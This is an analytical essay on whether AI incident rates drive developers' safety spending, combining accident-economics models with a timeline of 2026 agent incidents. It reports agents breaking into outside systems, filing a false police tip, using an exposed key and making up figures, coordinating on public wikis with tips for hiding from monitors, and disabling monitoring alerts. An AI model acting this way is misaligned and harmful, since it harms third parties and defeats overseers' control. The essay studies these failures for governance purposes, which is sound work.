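# Do observed incident rates drive safety investment when incidents go unreported?

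## What is being claimed, and what would test it?

Companies that build AI systems devote some of their money, staff time and computing power to making those systems safer. A common suggestion is that developers invest more in safety when they see more accidents and near misses. Similar claims are familiar from aviation, mining, medicine and railways. This causal claim has a weakness, because developers can react only to incidents they know about, and outsiders only to those they hear of.

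A 2026 case shows the difficulty. On July 18, Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted false information about an unsolved murder through a form on a Philadelphia police website. The model was performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages in an automated test, and the site's spam filter stopped the tip before it reached investigators. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Anthropic found the submission on September 28 and told the police on October 7.

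For 72 days, Anthropic did not know that its test had sent a false statement to the police, so it had no new reason to fix the test. The police did not know either, so they had no complaint to make. For the next nine days, only Anthropic knew, so it could learn from the event, but the police could not press it to act. According to the police statement in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026), Anthropic ended the testing process after the discovery and added a validation check for future tests. It could presumably have done both in July if it had found the tip then.

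### From event to spending

The claim involves a chain of steps. An event occurs, someone detects it and reports it inside the company, and the company discloses it outside. People then interpret the event by deciding how much it reveals about the risk, and somebody with a budget commits money or time. The risk may or may not fall as a result.

Detection differs from internal reporting because a system can log an incident without anyone reading the entry. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. In a letter to the company, the Office of Rep. Casar asked whether anyone at Anthropic or its evaluation partner, Irregular, had noticed odd activity before July 23, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs. If the logs existed and nobody was responsible for reviewing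 them, the developer had evidence of the incident but did not know it had happened.

Disclosure can also go wrong after a company has decided to disclose. On June 18 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that takes actions through software tools, got around blocks on Australia's Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI noticed in August and emailed the responsible agency's public mailbox on September 10. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that staff checked that mailbox once a day and that the agency took five more days to alert the national cyber security centre.

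People who agree on the facts can still interpret them differently. Anthropic wrote that the false tip and similar cases had "minimal real-world impact", while the Philadelphia police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Someone who agrees with Anthropic would fund a small repair, but someone who agrees with the police would probably want better monitoring of every test that connects to the internet.

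A developer can learn from an incident and pay for the fix without telling anyone, so disclosure matters mainly for safety spending that depends on other people's reactions.

### The terms

A restaurant kitchen supplies an everyday example of each term.

| Term | Meaning | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A condition that can lead to an incident, whether or not one has happened | A patch of oil on the floor |
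| Near miss | An event that could have caused harm and, by chance or through a late safeguard, did not | A cook slips on the oil and catches the counter |
| Incident | An event in which a system caused harm or crossed a limit that someone had set for it | The cook falls and burns an arm, or the fridge warms past its permitted temperature |
| Exposure | The amount of activity in which incidents could occur | The hours that cooks work |
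| True rate | Incidents per unit of exposure, seen or unseen | All falls per 1,000 hours |
| Observed rate | Incidents that a given audience knows of, per unit of exposure | Falls in the accident book per 1,000 hours |
| Reporting probability (q) | The chance that an incident which occurred enters the count in question | The chance that someone writes a fall in the book |
| Safety investment | Money, staff, computing power or delay that an organisation accepts in order to lower risk | Non-slip flooring, or opening an hour late to clean |

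Exposure is included because raw incident counts grow with activity. A kitchen that doubles its hours will have roughly twice as many falls on the same floor, and a developer that doubles its test runs should expect a similar increase in incidents.

People who count AI incidents define them differently. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, voluntary guidance issued in October 2026 by the US standards institute NIST and two security agencies, NSA and CISA, defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit limits, whether or not anyone outside is affected. It defines near misses separately, as events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*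 (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses "incident" for both harmful events and near misses. The European Union's AI Act has a narrower definition, in which a "serious incident" requires actual harm, such as a death or serious damage to property (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*). California's law SB 53 also mostly requires harm, but it covers cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

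Each of these definitions classifies the Philadelphia tip differently. Anthropic had told the model not to submit anything destructive but had not ruled out filling in forms. A false statement to the police plausibly crossed an implicit limit, and if the breach was significant enough, the tip was a control incident. Someone who thinks it crossed no limit would call it a near miss, since a filter caught it. Under the European wording, it would hardly count at all. An event can therefore be left out of a count even if nobody conceals it.

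Repeated failures are another counting problem. Anthropic's models also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live State Department website, which could count as one failure or as twenty. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count repeats as an open question. Totals vary as a result. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security firm Mitiga counts roughly 30 cases that four AI companies disclosed between July and October, and more than 80 in a personal tally. The executive's firm sells security, and the higher figure has no published method, but a gap of that size would be expected when counters use different rules.

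### Who knows, and what they can do about it

The observed incident rate depends on who is observing. The developer's rate is based on what its own staff and monitors find, and other developers' rates are based on what they hear from their competitors. Outsiders (the people affected, governments, courts, insurers, customers and the press) form a third group, but they do not all learn of incidents together. The federal guidance treats contacting affected parties, notifying government and publishing as separate practices.

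News of an incident can reach one audience and not another because it is shared through different channels. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides for a May workshop, distinguishes the ongoing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society from formal notification of a designated authority. A developer might warn its rivals about a failure that falls below the threshold for notifying a regulator.

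Rival developers may well learn from each other's accidents. According to Straight Arrow News' *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations*, OpenAI confirmed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic then reported that a review of its own tests had found three break-ins. This sequence is consistent with Anthropic learning from OpenAI's accident but doesn't establish it, since Anthropic could have had its own reasons to look.

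Knowledge of incidents can raise safety spending in two main ways. A developer may spend more because incidents change its own estimate of the risk (the learning channel) or because customers, courts, insurers or governments react (the pressure channel). Wei and Heim draw a similar distinction between two goals of reporting systems, safety learning and accountability. They find that few systems pursue both, because the goals tend to require opposite designs. A company that expects a fine for what it reports will report less. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes the same tension within a single report. A candid account of what failed and what the engineers knew helps prevent a repeat, but it may help a plaintiff or prosecutor just as much.

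Missing incidents can affect the two channels, learning and pressure, differently depending on whether the developer knows about them. When a developer never detects an incident, it doesn't update its estimate of the risk, and outsiders usually don't hear about the incident unless they are its victims, so both channels fail. When a developer knows about an incident but keeps it quiet, it can still learn fully from it, but most of the pressure disappears. Some may remain if managers fear that the story will come out. A developer with a low public incident count may therefore be learning a great deal in private. It is also possible for a developer to disclose everything it finds and learn very little because it hardly looked.

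### What a test would need

Testing the claim requires a record of safety spending from well before an incident to well after it. Announcements are a poor substitute because they can leave out the amount spent. Accounts of the Philadelphia case, for example, don't give the cost of the new validation check, which could have been an afternoon's work or the start of a permanent team. The record should also include delays and computing power, since postponing a training run can cost more than hiring new staff.

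Spending may rise for reasons unrelated to the incident, so a test also needs a comparison group of developers that had no such incident or had not yet found it. In autumn 2026, on the day Anthropic published its report on the false tip and the visa forms, the White House said it now required all AI companies to notify affected parties and deal with such incidents, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. The federal guidance followed within days. A developer with no known incidents might also have raised its safety budget that month, so comparing only Anthropic's spending before and after would mean attributing the whole rise to its own incidents.

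Late discovery of incidents, though bad for safety, helps somewhat to separate the two channels. Before an incident is detected, it cannot affect spending through either channel, so any rise in spending during that period must have another cause. Between detection and disclosure, only the learning channel is fully open, though the developer may also respond to pressure it anticipates. After disclosure, both channels are open. In the Philadelphia case, detection and disclosure were nine days apart, far too short a time for a budget to change visibly, and other incidents occurred in the same months. Anthropic said that it had restricted some kinds of internet access during testing because of the incidents it had uncovered, but it announced this when the White House and the police already knew, so the restriction cannot be attributed to one channel. The method would be stronger with many incidents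 and varied delays.

The last requirement is a known reporting probability, q. The observed rate is the true rate multiplied by q, so without an estimate of q, a rising count could mean more incidents or better reporting. Some fields have an estimate. For example, Wei and Heim cite a study that estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported. An AI developer could partly estimate q by planting known violations in its own tests and counting how many its monitors detect, although the result would hold only for violations like the planted ones.

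Counts from automated monitors alone can't replace reports from people. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Even that figure makes detection look better than it is, because it covers only incidents that people or monitors detected.

### When spending produces the incidents

Comparing developers might well show that those with higher observed incident rates spend more on safety, but this would be weak evidence that the rates drive the spending, because causation can run the other way. Monitoring is a form of safety investment, and a company that spends more on monitoring finds more incidents.

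Both of the large disclosures in the autumn of 2026 followed searches by the developers themselves. *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), from the conservative outlet PJ Media, reproduces a passage in which Anthropic explains that it found most of its cases through a review of transcripts that began in July. The review started with cybersecurity tests, then expanded to a much wider range of cases in which Claude could have reached the internet, and finally to less severe behaviour. Each extension could add to the count without any change in how the models behaved. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI found the Medicare breach while searching for misaligned activity, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend.

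Suppose two developers each carry out a million test runs a year, and ten incidents occur at each. The first has cheap monitoring and finds two incidents, while the second pays for thorough monitoring and finds eight. The second developer records four times as many incidents and has the larger safety budget, as the claim predicts, even though no incident caused either developer to spend anything. If the second developer also spends on prevention and halves its true incident rate, five incidents occur and it finds four, so it still appears twice as dangerous as the first.

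Growth can also produce the same pattern. A developer that expands quickly will run more tests, have more incidents and hire more people of every sort, including safety staff. Dividing the incident count by exposure and measuring safety spending as a share of all spending each remove some of this effect.

The circularity is harder to remove, but two steps would reduce it. One is to measure spending on detection separately from spending on prevention and repair, and to check whether prevention and repair spending rises after known incidents do. The other is to give extra weight to incidents that came to light without the developer's monitoring. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken into its systems, five days before OpenAI confirmed that the attack had come from its models. That announcement did not depend on OpenAI's monitoring budget, so any spending by OpenAI in response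 is better evidence than its response to an incident it found itself. Giving such incidents more weight would skew the sample, however, because victims are more likely to notice a break-in than a stray web form.

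## Why would more incidents lead to more safety spending?

The expectation that incidents raise safety spending comes from the economics of accidents, where anyone who might cause an accident weighs the cost of precautions against the losses they prevent. In an example from Shavell's (2002) *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, an accident would cause losses of 100. Its probability is 15% without care, 10% with moderate care, which costs 3, and 8% with high care, which costs 6. Moving from no care to moderate care costs 3 and reduces expected losses by 5, but moving from moderate to high care costs another 3 and reduces them by only 2. Someone who bears the whole loss will therefore choose moderate care and accept a 10% chance of an accident.

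Suppose the activity were twice as dangerous, with probabilities of 30%, 20% and 16%. High care would then reduce expected losses by 4 more than moderate care, for the same extra cost of 3, so the same person would pay for it.

### A formula for safety effort

An AI developer has many possible levels of effort to choose from, so a formula is more convenient than a list. Assume for now that every incident comes to light. Let s be the units of safety effort per year and c the cost of a unit. R is the number of incidents a year that would happen without any effort, k measures how well effort works, and D is the loss that the developer itself bears per incident. The developer picks s to minimise

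c·s + R·exp(−k·s)·D

The first term is the cost of the effort, and the second is the expected loss from the incidents that still happen. Each unit of effort removes the same fraction of the remaining incidents (about 39% if k = 0.5), so each unit prevents fewer incidents than the one before.

The total is lowest at the point where a little more effort costs exactly as much as it saves:

c = k·R·exp(−k·s)·D

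Solving for s gives

s = (1/k)·ln(k·R·D/c)

If k·R·D is smaller than c, even the first bit of effort costs more than it saves, and the developer does nothing.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that c = $1m, k = 0.5, R = 4 a year and D = $10m. Then k·R·D/c is 20, the logarithm of 20 is about 3, and the best choice is about 6 units of effort, which costs the developer $6m a year. Incidents fall from 4 a year to 0.2, or one every five years. Changing only R gives the following.

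| Incidents a year without effort (R) | Units of effort (s) | Safety spending a year | Incidents a year that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | $0 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 1.4 | $1.4m | 0.2 |
| 4 | 6.0 | $6.0m | 0.2 |
| 8 | 7.4 | $7.4m | 0.2 |
| 40 | 10.6 | $10.6m | 0.2 |

Effort rises with the logarithm of the rate, R. Once the developer spends anything, each doubling of R adds 1.4 units, whether R goes from 4 to 8 or from 400 to 800. So the claim holds in this model, but the response is weak. A developer whose systems are ten times as dangerous as the baseline spends less than twice as much.

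The last column shows why it is hard to test the claim by comparing companies. The number of remaining incidents is c/(k·D), which doesn't contain R. Five developers with the table's five values of R would all report the same incident rate, so a researcher would find no relationship between incidents and budgets, even though danger explains all of the difference in spending. If the developers differed in D instead, those with the most to lose would spend more and have fewer incidents, and the researcher might conclude that incidents discourage safety spending. It would be better to follow one developer over time, for instance when a new model raises its R.

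In the formula, learning affects the developer's estimate of R, or of k if an incident shows that a safeguard is weaker than the developer thought, and pressure affects D. An incomplete count of incidents will usually make the estimate of R too low. A developer that knew all of these quantities exactly would have no reason to respond to one more incident, because it would already expect some.

### What sets the developer's loss

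D depends mainly on liability, lost customers, insurance and regulation.

If there is no liability, the injurers in Shavell's model take no care, because care costs money and they don't pay for the harm it prevents. Under strict liability, an injurer pays for every accident it causes, so D equals the full harm, and the level of care that minimizes the injurer's total costs is also the best one for society. Under a negligence rule, an injurer pays only if it took less care than the courts require. A developer would spend just enough to meet that requirement, since it would then owe nothing for the incidents that still happened. Further incidents would raise its liability-driven spending only if they led courts to require more care.

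A negligence rule also does little to limit how often people do risky things. In another of Shavell's examples, each outing with a dog costs the owner 3 in care and causes 10 in expected losses to others. Two outings would be best for the owner and others combined, but the owner takes three because a careful owner isn't liable for the 10. Similarly, a developer could run each risky test carefully but still run too many of them.

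Customers add to D when they are harmed themselves. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) argues that market forces supplement liability for accidents involving a company's own product and for small risks, but discipline companies much less when a catastrophe would harm outsiders. A police force that receives a false tip from somebody's automated test is one such outsider. Some evidence suggests that business customers care about reliability. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues 2026) cites a survey in which some 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their adoption of AI over concerns about errors and malfunctions. That presumably reduces developers' sales, though the figure reflects general worries rather than reactions to particular incidents.

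Insurance replaces an uncertain loss with a premium, so incidents still affect the policyholder only if they change the premium or the terms, which at present they mostly don't. Trout and colleagues report that most of the risk from AI agents is covered by ordinary cyber, professional and general liability policies whose insurers never priced it. Insurers have begun to write exclusions for AI, which would return the loss to the policyholder and raise D.

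Regulators can impose fines or stop a product, and an accident can bring new rules for everyone. An expert surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) remarked that developers will want to avoid the backlash from an "AI Three Mile Island", a reference to the 1979 accident at an American nuclear plant. This gives each developer a reason to be careful, but not a sufficient one. Trout points out that such an accident would damage the whole industry's reputation, and a company deciding on its own precautions has little reason to consider its competitors' losses.

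### Harm that the developer does not pay for

D is likely to be smaller than the loss to society. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, treats this as a market failure. Companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and many of the harms fall on third parties, such as people whose faces appear in fake intimate images. The previous edition, from 2025, made much the same argument and compared the problem with pollution and tobacco. It also acknowledged that there was a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market, so the case for underinvestment rested on economic theory and evidence from other fields.

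Another reason is that nobody can pay more than they have. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that someone with assets of $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. Similarly, an electricity company with assets of $100m may spend too little on the safety of a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. Under strict liability, injurers with very few assets take no care, and above that point their care increases with their assets.

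In the baseline example, suppose that each incident does $100m of harm but the developer has only $10m to lose. The developer chooses 6 units of effort, which leaves 0.2 incidents a year. If it had to pay for all the harm, it would choose the socially best level of 10.6 units, which would leave 0.02. By choosing less, the developer saves $4.6m a year in effort, while society bears an extra $18m a year in expected harm. More incidents don't close the gap of 4.6 units, because doubling R raises both the developer's choice and the socially best level by 1.4 units.

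Large AI companies can presumably pay for most incidents like those that came to light in 2026, so the limit on assets matters mainly for small developers and for catastrophes. Trout and colleagues consider a catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damages, which very few companies could cover. Expecting a government bailout would further weaken a company's incentive to spend on safety.

Economists have qualified Shavell's result. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* discusses how injurers with limited assets can, under some conditions, take too much care. A company that spends money on precautions has less left for a court to award, so it may in effect be spending its victims' money and may spend too much. The paper argues that this can't happen when precautions reduce only the size of the harm and not its probability. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* disputes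 Shavell's narrower finding that injurers with limited assets take more care under negligence than under strict liability. Shavell assumed that care takes effort but no money. When care costs money, as AI safety mostly does, the ranking reverses. I see little in either objection to suggest that limited assets leave incentives intact.

Compulsory insurance is one possible remedy. Shavell (2004), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that it tends to improve incentives if insurers can observe how careful the policyholder is, and to weaken them if insurers can't. Trout's 2025 article proposes a specialised insurer, ideally owned by its policyholders, that would cover a few major AI developers for catastrophic risks. Trout has a commercial interest in the idea because he works for a company that underwrites AI risk. But he and Shavell both emphasise that the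 insurer must be able to see what the developer is doing, and that condition seems right.

### What a race does to the cost of effort

Safety work takes time as well as money. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) accepts that safety may be somewhat profitable if the market demands it or companies fear costly regulation, but warns that a race between developers may distort the comparison of costs and benefits.

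In the formula, a race raises c. Suppose that each unit of effort still costs $1m in staff and computing power but now also delays a release, which loses $1m in sales. Because c has doubled to $2m, the developer cuts its effort from 6 units to 4.6, and the remaining incidents double to 0.4 a year. Its total cost rises from $6m to $9.2m, half of it in lost sales. An outsider who could see only the safety budget would see it fall from $6m to $4.6m.

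Effort depends on the ratio of R to c, so if incidents double but a race also doubles the cost of effort, effort stays the same. A developer could take the additional incidents seriously and still put in no more effort.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can all change whether competition has this effect. In a recent economic model, competition pushes some companies to spend more on safety.

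### A market where competition raises spending

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, considers one provider of a language model and several firms that build competing products on it, such as travel agencies with chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a fine, while the provider loses nothing directly.

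The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training. It then bargains separately with each firm over the fee for using the model. The firms choose how much safety training to add with their own data, and finally compete for customers.

Tsoy assumes that accidents grow in proportion to use and that costs grow in proportion to accidents, so a firm's thousandth accident costs it as much as its first. Training reduces the accident cost per unit of output to b/N^β. Here N is the effective amount of safety data, b is the size of the accident penalty and β measures how quickly more data helps. Each firm wants a total amount of safety data equal to

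N = (β·b·A/λ)^(1/(1+β))

where λ is the price of the data and A measures how strongly the firm's profit depends on its costs. The firm buys whatever part of this total the provider's training hasn't already supplied. If accidents become more common or more expensive, b rises and the firm wants more safety. With β = 1, for example, doubling b raises the desired total by 41%, compared with 23% for a doubling of R in the baseline example above. The two models measure effort in different units, but in both of them it rises by less than the danger does.

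Tsoy assumes that accidents cost firms money, so this agreement is not independent evidence that incidents drive spending. The model adds an account of how competition and bargaining change the response.

Competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals, so its gain comes largely at their expense. If enough firms sell similar products, they may even invest more than is best for firms and consumers together, leaving out the direct harm accidents do to consumers. In Tsoy's formula, this takes at least eight firms when products are midway between unrelated and identical. But competition also reduces profits, and each additional firm lowers the amount of safety that every firm wants.

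The provider is in a worse position. Its training makes every firm's product safer, but bargaining leaves it with only part of the gain, so it may invest too little. The firms would collectively be willing to pay for more, but each negotiates alone. Making the provider liable doesn't necessarily help. If a regulator only moves existing liability from the firms to the provider, the provider raises its fees to match and nobody's investment changes. Adding new liability can increase investment, but it also reduces profits, and the net effect is positive only if training can prevent enough of the accidents it covers. In Tsoy's model, minimum safety standards never reduce total investment, though very strict ones could drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy assumes that regulators enforce the standards perfectly.

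These results are compatible with the worry about races, because in Tsoy's model safety training costs money but no time, and nobody gains by releasing first. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that the firms are identical and that the AI model doesn't give any of them enough of an advantage to drive out the others. The companies racing to build the most capable systems correspond to Tsoy's provider, which has weaker safety incentives than the firms even without a race. The finding that competition encourages safety applies best to ordinary businesses using AI, where accidents are frequent and whoever deployed the system pays for them fairly soon.

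### Spending on forecasts

Developers may base their safety spending mostly on what they expect future systems to be able to do. In that case, past incident counts would matter little.

There is good evidence that some safety spending responds to what models can do rather than to past incidents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how several developers announced in 2025 that new models had triggered early-warning alerts, or that they couldn't rule out that further testing would show the models had crossed a capability threshold, and strengthened their safeguards as a precaution. The thresholds come from frameworks in which developers commit in advance to certain measures if, for example, a model can meaningfully help novices to create biological weapons. The report summarises the frameworks of twelve developers as they stood around its publication in February 2026. The triggers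 it lists are all levels of capability or risk, not numbers of past incidents.

The formula allows for this, because a developer can forecast R and D without having had an incident. Suppose a developer expects a disaster once a century (R = 0.01) and would lose $10 billion from it. With c and k as before, its best choice is 7.8 units of effort, compared with 6 in the baseline example, which has four incidents a year. The incident count would be zero in almost every year, so a developer that waited for it to rise would spend nothing until after the disaster.

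The speed of AI progress also counts against relying on past incidents. Trout and colleagues say that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own is doubling roughly every four months, too fast for the models insurers normally rely on, which are based on past losses. The insurers' difficulty is a reason to doubt that a developer's incidents from last year reveal much about this year's AI models. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers price policies partly on performance tests instead, much as cyber insurers can use simulated attacks. But they also want the industry to build a shared database of incidents, so they evidently think past incidents are of some use.

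I think the forecasting view is right about rare catastrophes but overstated as a general account. Forecasts rely on tests, which can miss problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same. A developer that looked only at the benchmarks would have missed the problem, but user reports might have revealed it. Such failures are also common enough to count, unlike the disasters that the capability thresholds are for.

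The precautions of 2025 show that safety spending can rise without an incident. Incidents may still affect spending, because a developer's forecast may depend on the incidents it has seen. After its test agents first broke into another company's systems, a developer that had believed its tests were isolated would have had good reason to revise its forecast and spend more, while one that had already expected such break-ins would have learned little.

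## How many AI incidents come to light, and who finds them?

A developer can revise its forecast only after it finds an incident, and in 2026 developers often found incidents weeks or months late. The table lists the year's main cases in the order they began.

| Case | When it happened | When the developer learned of it | When outsiders learned of it | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models break into outside systems during Anthropic's security tests | From April | About July 23 | July 30 | Anthropic, reviewing past tests |
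| An OpenAI model uses an exposed access key | May 15 | May 25 | September 16 | OpenAI |
| OpenAI agents post on public wikis | Mainly May 24 to June 22 | Unclear, possibly June | September 4 | Outside researchers |
| Agents, some of them linked to OpenAI, probe three public data sites | May 25 to June 21 | Not public | September 23 | Outside researchers |
| An OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal | June 18 | August | September 10 (government), September 23 (public) | OpenAI |
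| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July 11 to 13 | July 20 | July 16 (the breach), July 21 (OpenAI's part in it) | Hugging Face |
| Claude models send a false police tip and file visa applications | July 18 (tip) | September 28 (tip) | October 7 (police) | Anthropic |

Two of the cases came from tests of hacking skill. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems when its agents reached the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their exercises and broke into its systems. Lemieux and Abouzeid's *Deviant Machines* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, Claude models reached real systems despite instructions saying they had no internet access, and that one published a malicious software package that 15 machines installed. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026)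 dates the earliest of these tests to April. Rep. Casar's letter to Anthropic suggests that the company noticed the breaches around July 23.

The other agents were doing ordinary work. Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia* reports that the one in the Medicare case was researching public information about medicines. The agent opened some non-public files, though the portal holds statistics and no individual medical records. The model that used someone else's exposed access key was looking for earnings figures for a California county. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* reports that it failed to get them and made some up. The agents on the wikis were allowed to read the web but not write to it, yet they used the pages to swap answers and ways around their restrictions.

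### Who notices first

Outsiders learned of the Hugging Face breach within five days. In every other case, at least 80 days passed between the first event and the news. The most likely reason is that Hugging Face was able to notice the breach itself. It is a technology company with a security team, and OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first statement that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the activity before the two companies exchanged information. An agency has much less evidence of a problem when all it can see is one more visitor to its statistics portal.

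OpenAI, meanwhile, did not know that the intruders were its own agents. According to its technical report on the breach, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on July 17 to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, while investigating a new alert, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the breach.

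The table gives a single date for when OpenAI learned of the breach, but some people at the company had seen warning signs more than six weeks before it began. Around May 26, an OpenAI team saw agents leaving each other messages on an internal system and reaching the internet against the rules. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that responders traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board, and that on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. Another alert on July 5 led OpenAI to take the affected system offline, but testing resumed on July 7 and the breach began four days later. The leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped what the messages between agents meant.

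TNW's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* argues that audits and outside researchers have found the agent breakouts at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that automated detection never has. OpenAI's timeline contradicts this, at least for the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's monitors raised alerts beforehand, but the people who investigated the alerts misjudged what they had found. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its monitors work, but the timeline also shows that its staff let a test continue two weeks before the breach, so it doesn't read like an attempt to look good.

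A case in September went better. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when a model in training reached the live internet, OpenAI's expanded monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI also replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident through the new system, which raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach. The replay is weaker evidence than the live case, since OpenAI presumably improved the system with that incident in mind.

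### Known inside the company and unknown outside

An incident can come to light late because the company is slow to find it or because it is slow to disclose it. The Philadelphia police heard about the false tip after 81 days, mostly because Anthropic hadn't found it yet. The public heard about the exposed access key after 124 days. OpenAI had discovered that case ten days after it happened, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, a Romanian news report, so the company knew about it for 114 days before the public did. Better monitoring would have greatly shortened the delay in the Anthropic case but would have made little difference in the OpenAI case.

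OpenAI published the access-key case on September 16 along with five others. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the company describing its earlier disclosures as "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". In one of the six cases, models uploaded files to the internet so they could cite them. OpenAI discovered this on May 25, but the earliest example dated from October 2025, so detection was also slow in that case.

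It is harder to say what OpenAI knew about the wikis. Two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found the posts in late August while searching the open web for unauthorised agent activity. Reuters published the story on September 4. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

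Unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters that they had known about the agents' posts for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone and did not say when it had learned of the posts. The researchers' best guess, in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, is that OpenAI employees found out a day before the activity collapsed in late June. They infer this partly from visits to the wiki that they linked to OpenAI. If they are right, some OpenAI staff knew almost three weeks before the Hugging Face breach that the company's agents were using a public website as a message board.

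Outsiders also learned of the wiki posts at different times. The wiki's moderators started deleting pages in June, presumably without knowing who was behind them. The European Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI by September 7 but would not say when it arrived. Nolan also reports that Rep. Pat Ryan complained that OpenAI had refused to answer when he and Rep. Casar asked about similar cases after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI says in its defence that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents.

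The largest claim about hidden incidents comes from a lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI on November 16 for unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says this is more than OpenAI has disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers have found.

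The figure remains an allegation. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that nobody has confirmed that the 80 cases the company reported were separate cyberattacks. OpenAI told NPR that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. In a fuller reply, quoted in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. Neither reply, as quoted, disputes the number.

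The figure depends heavily on what counts as losing control. A company answering an investigator may include minor cases to avoid being accused of leaving something out. But if the figure is roughly right, OpenAI could learn from far more incidents than the public could react to. The figure also leaves out any incidents that OpenAI itself missed.

### What the searches miss

The table can't include incidents that nobody has found, but there are reasons to think there are many. One is that monitoring was incomplete. After the Hugging Face breach, NPR reports, OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. It now monitors all evaluations and all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) of its most advanced models, which suggests that some of this activity was previously unmonitored.

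Agents can also interfere with detection. According to the Associated Press, the California complaint cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The posts on the German wiki included tips for hiding from human monitors. A monitor's count will leave out incidents involving the agents best at evading it, so these missing incidents aren't a random sample.

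Anthropic's count of incidents grew as its review widened beyond cybersecurity tests. The company first reported three break-ins. Lemieux and Abouzeid's later account lists four, and Anthropic added the visa forms and the false tip in October.

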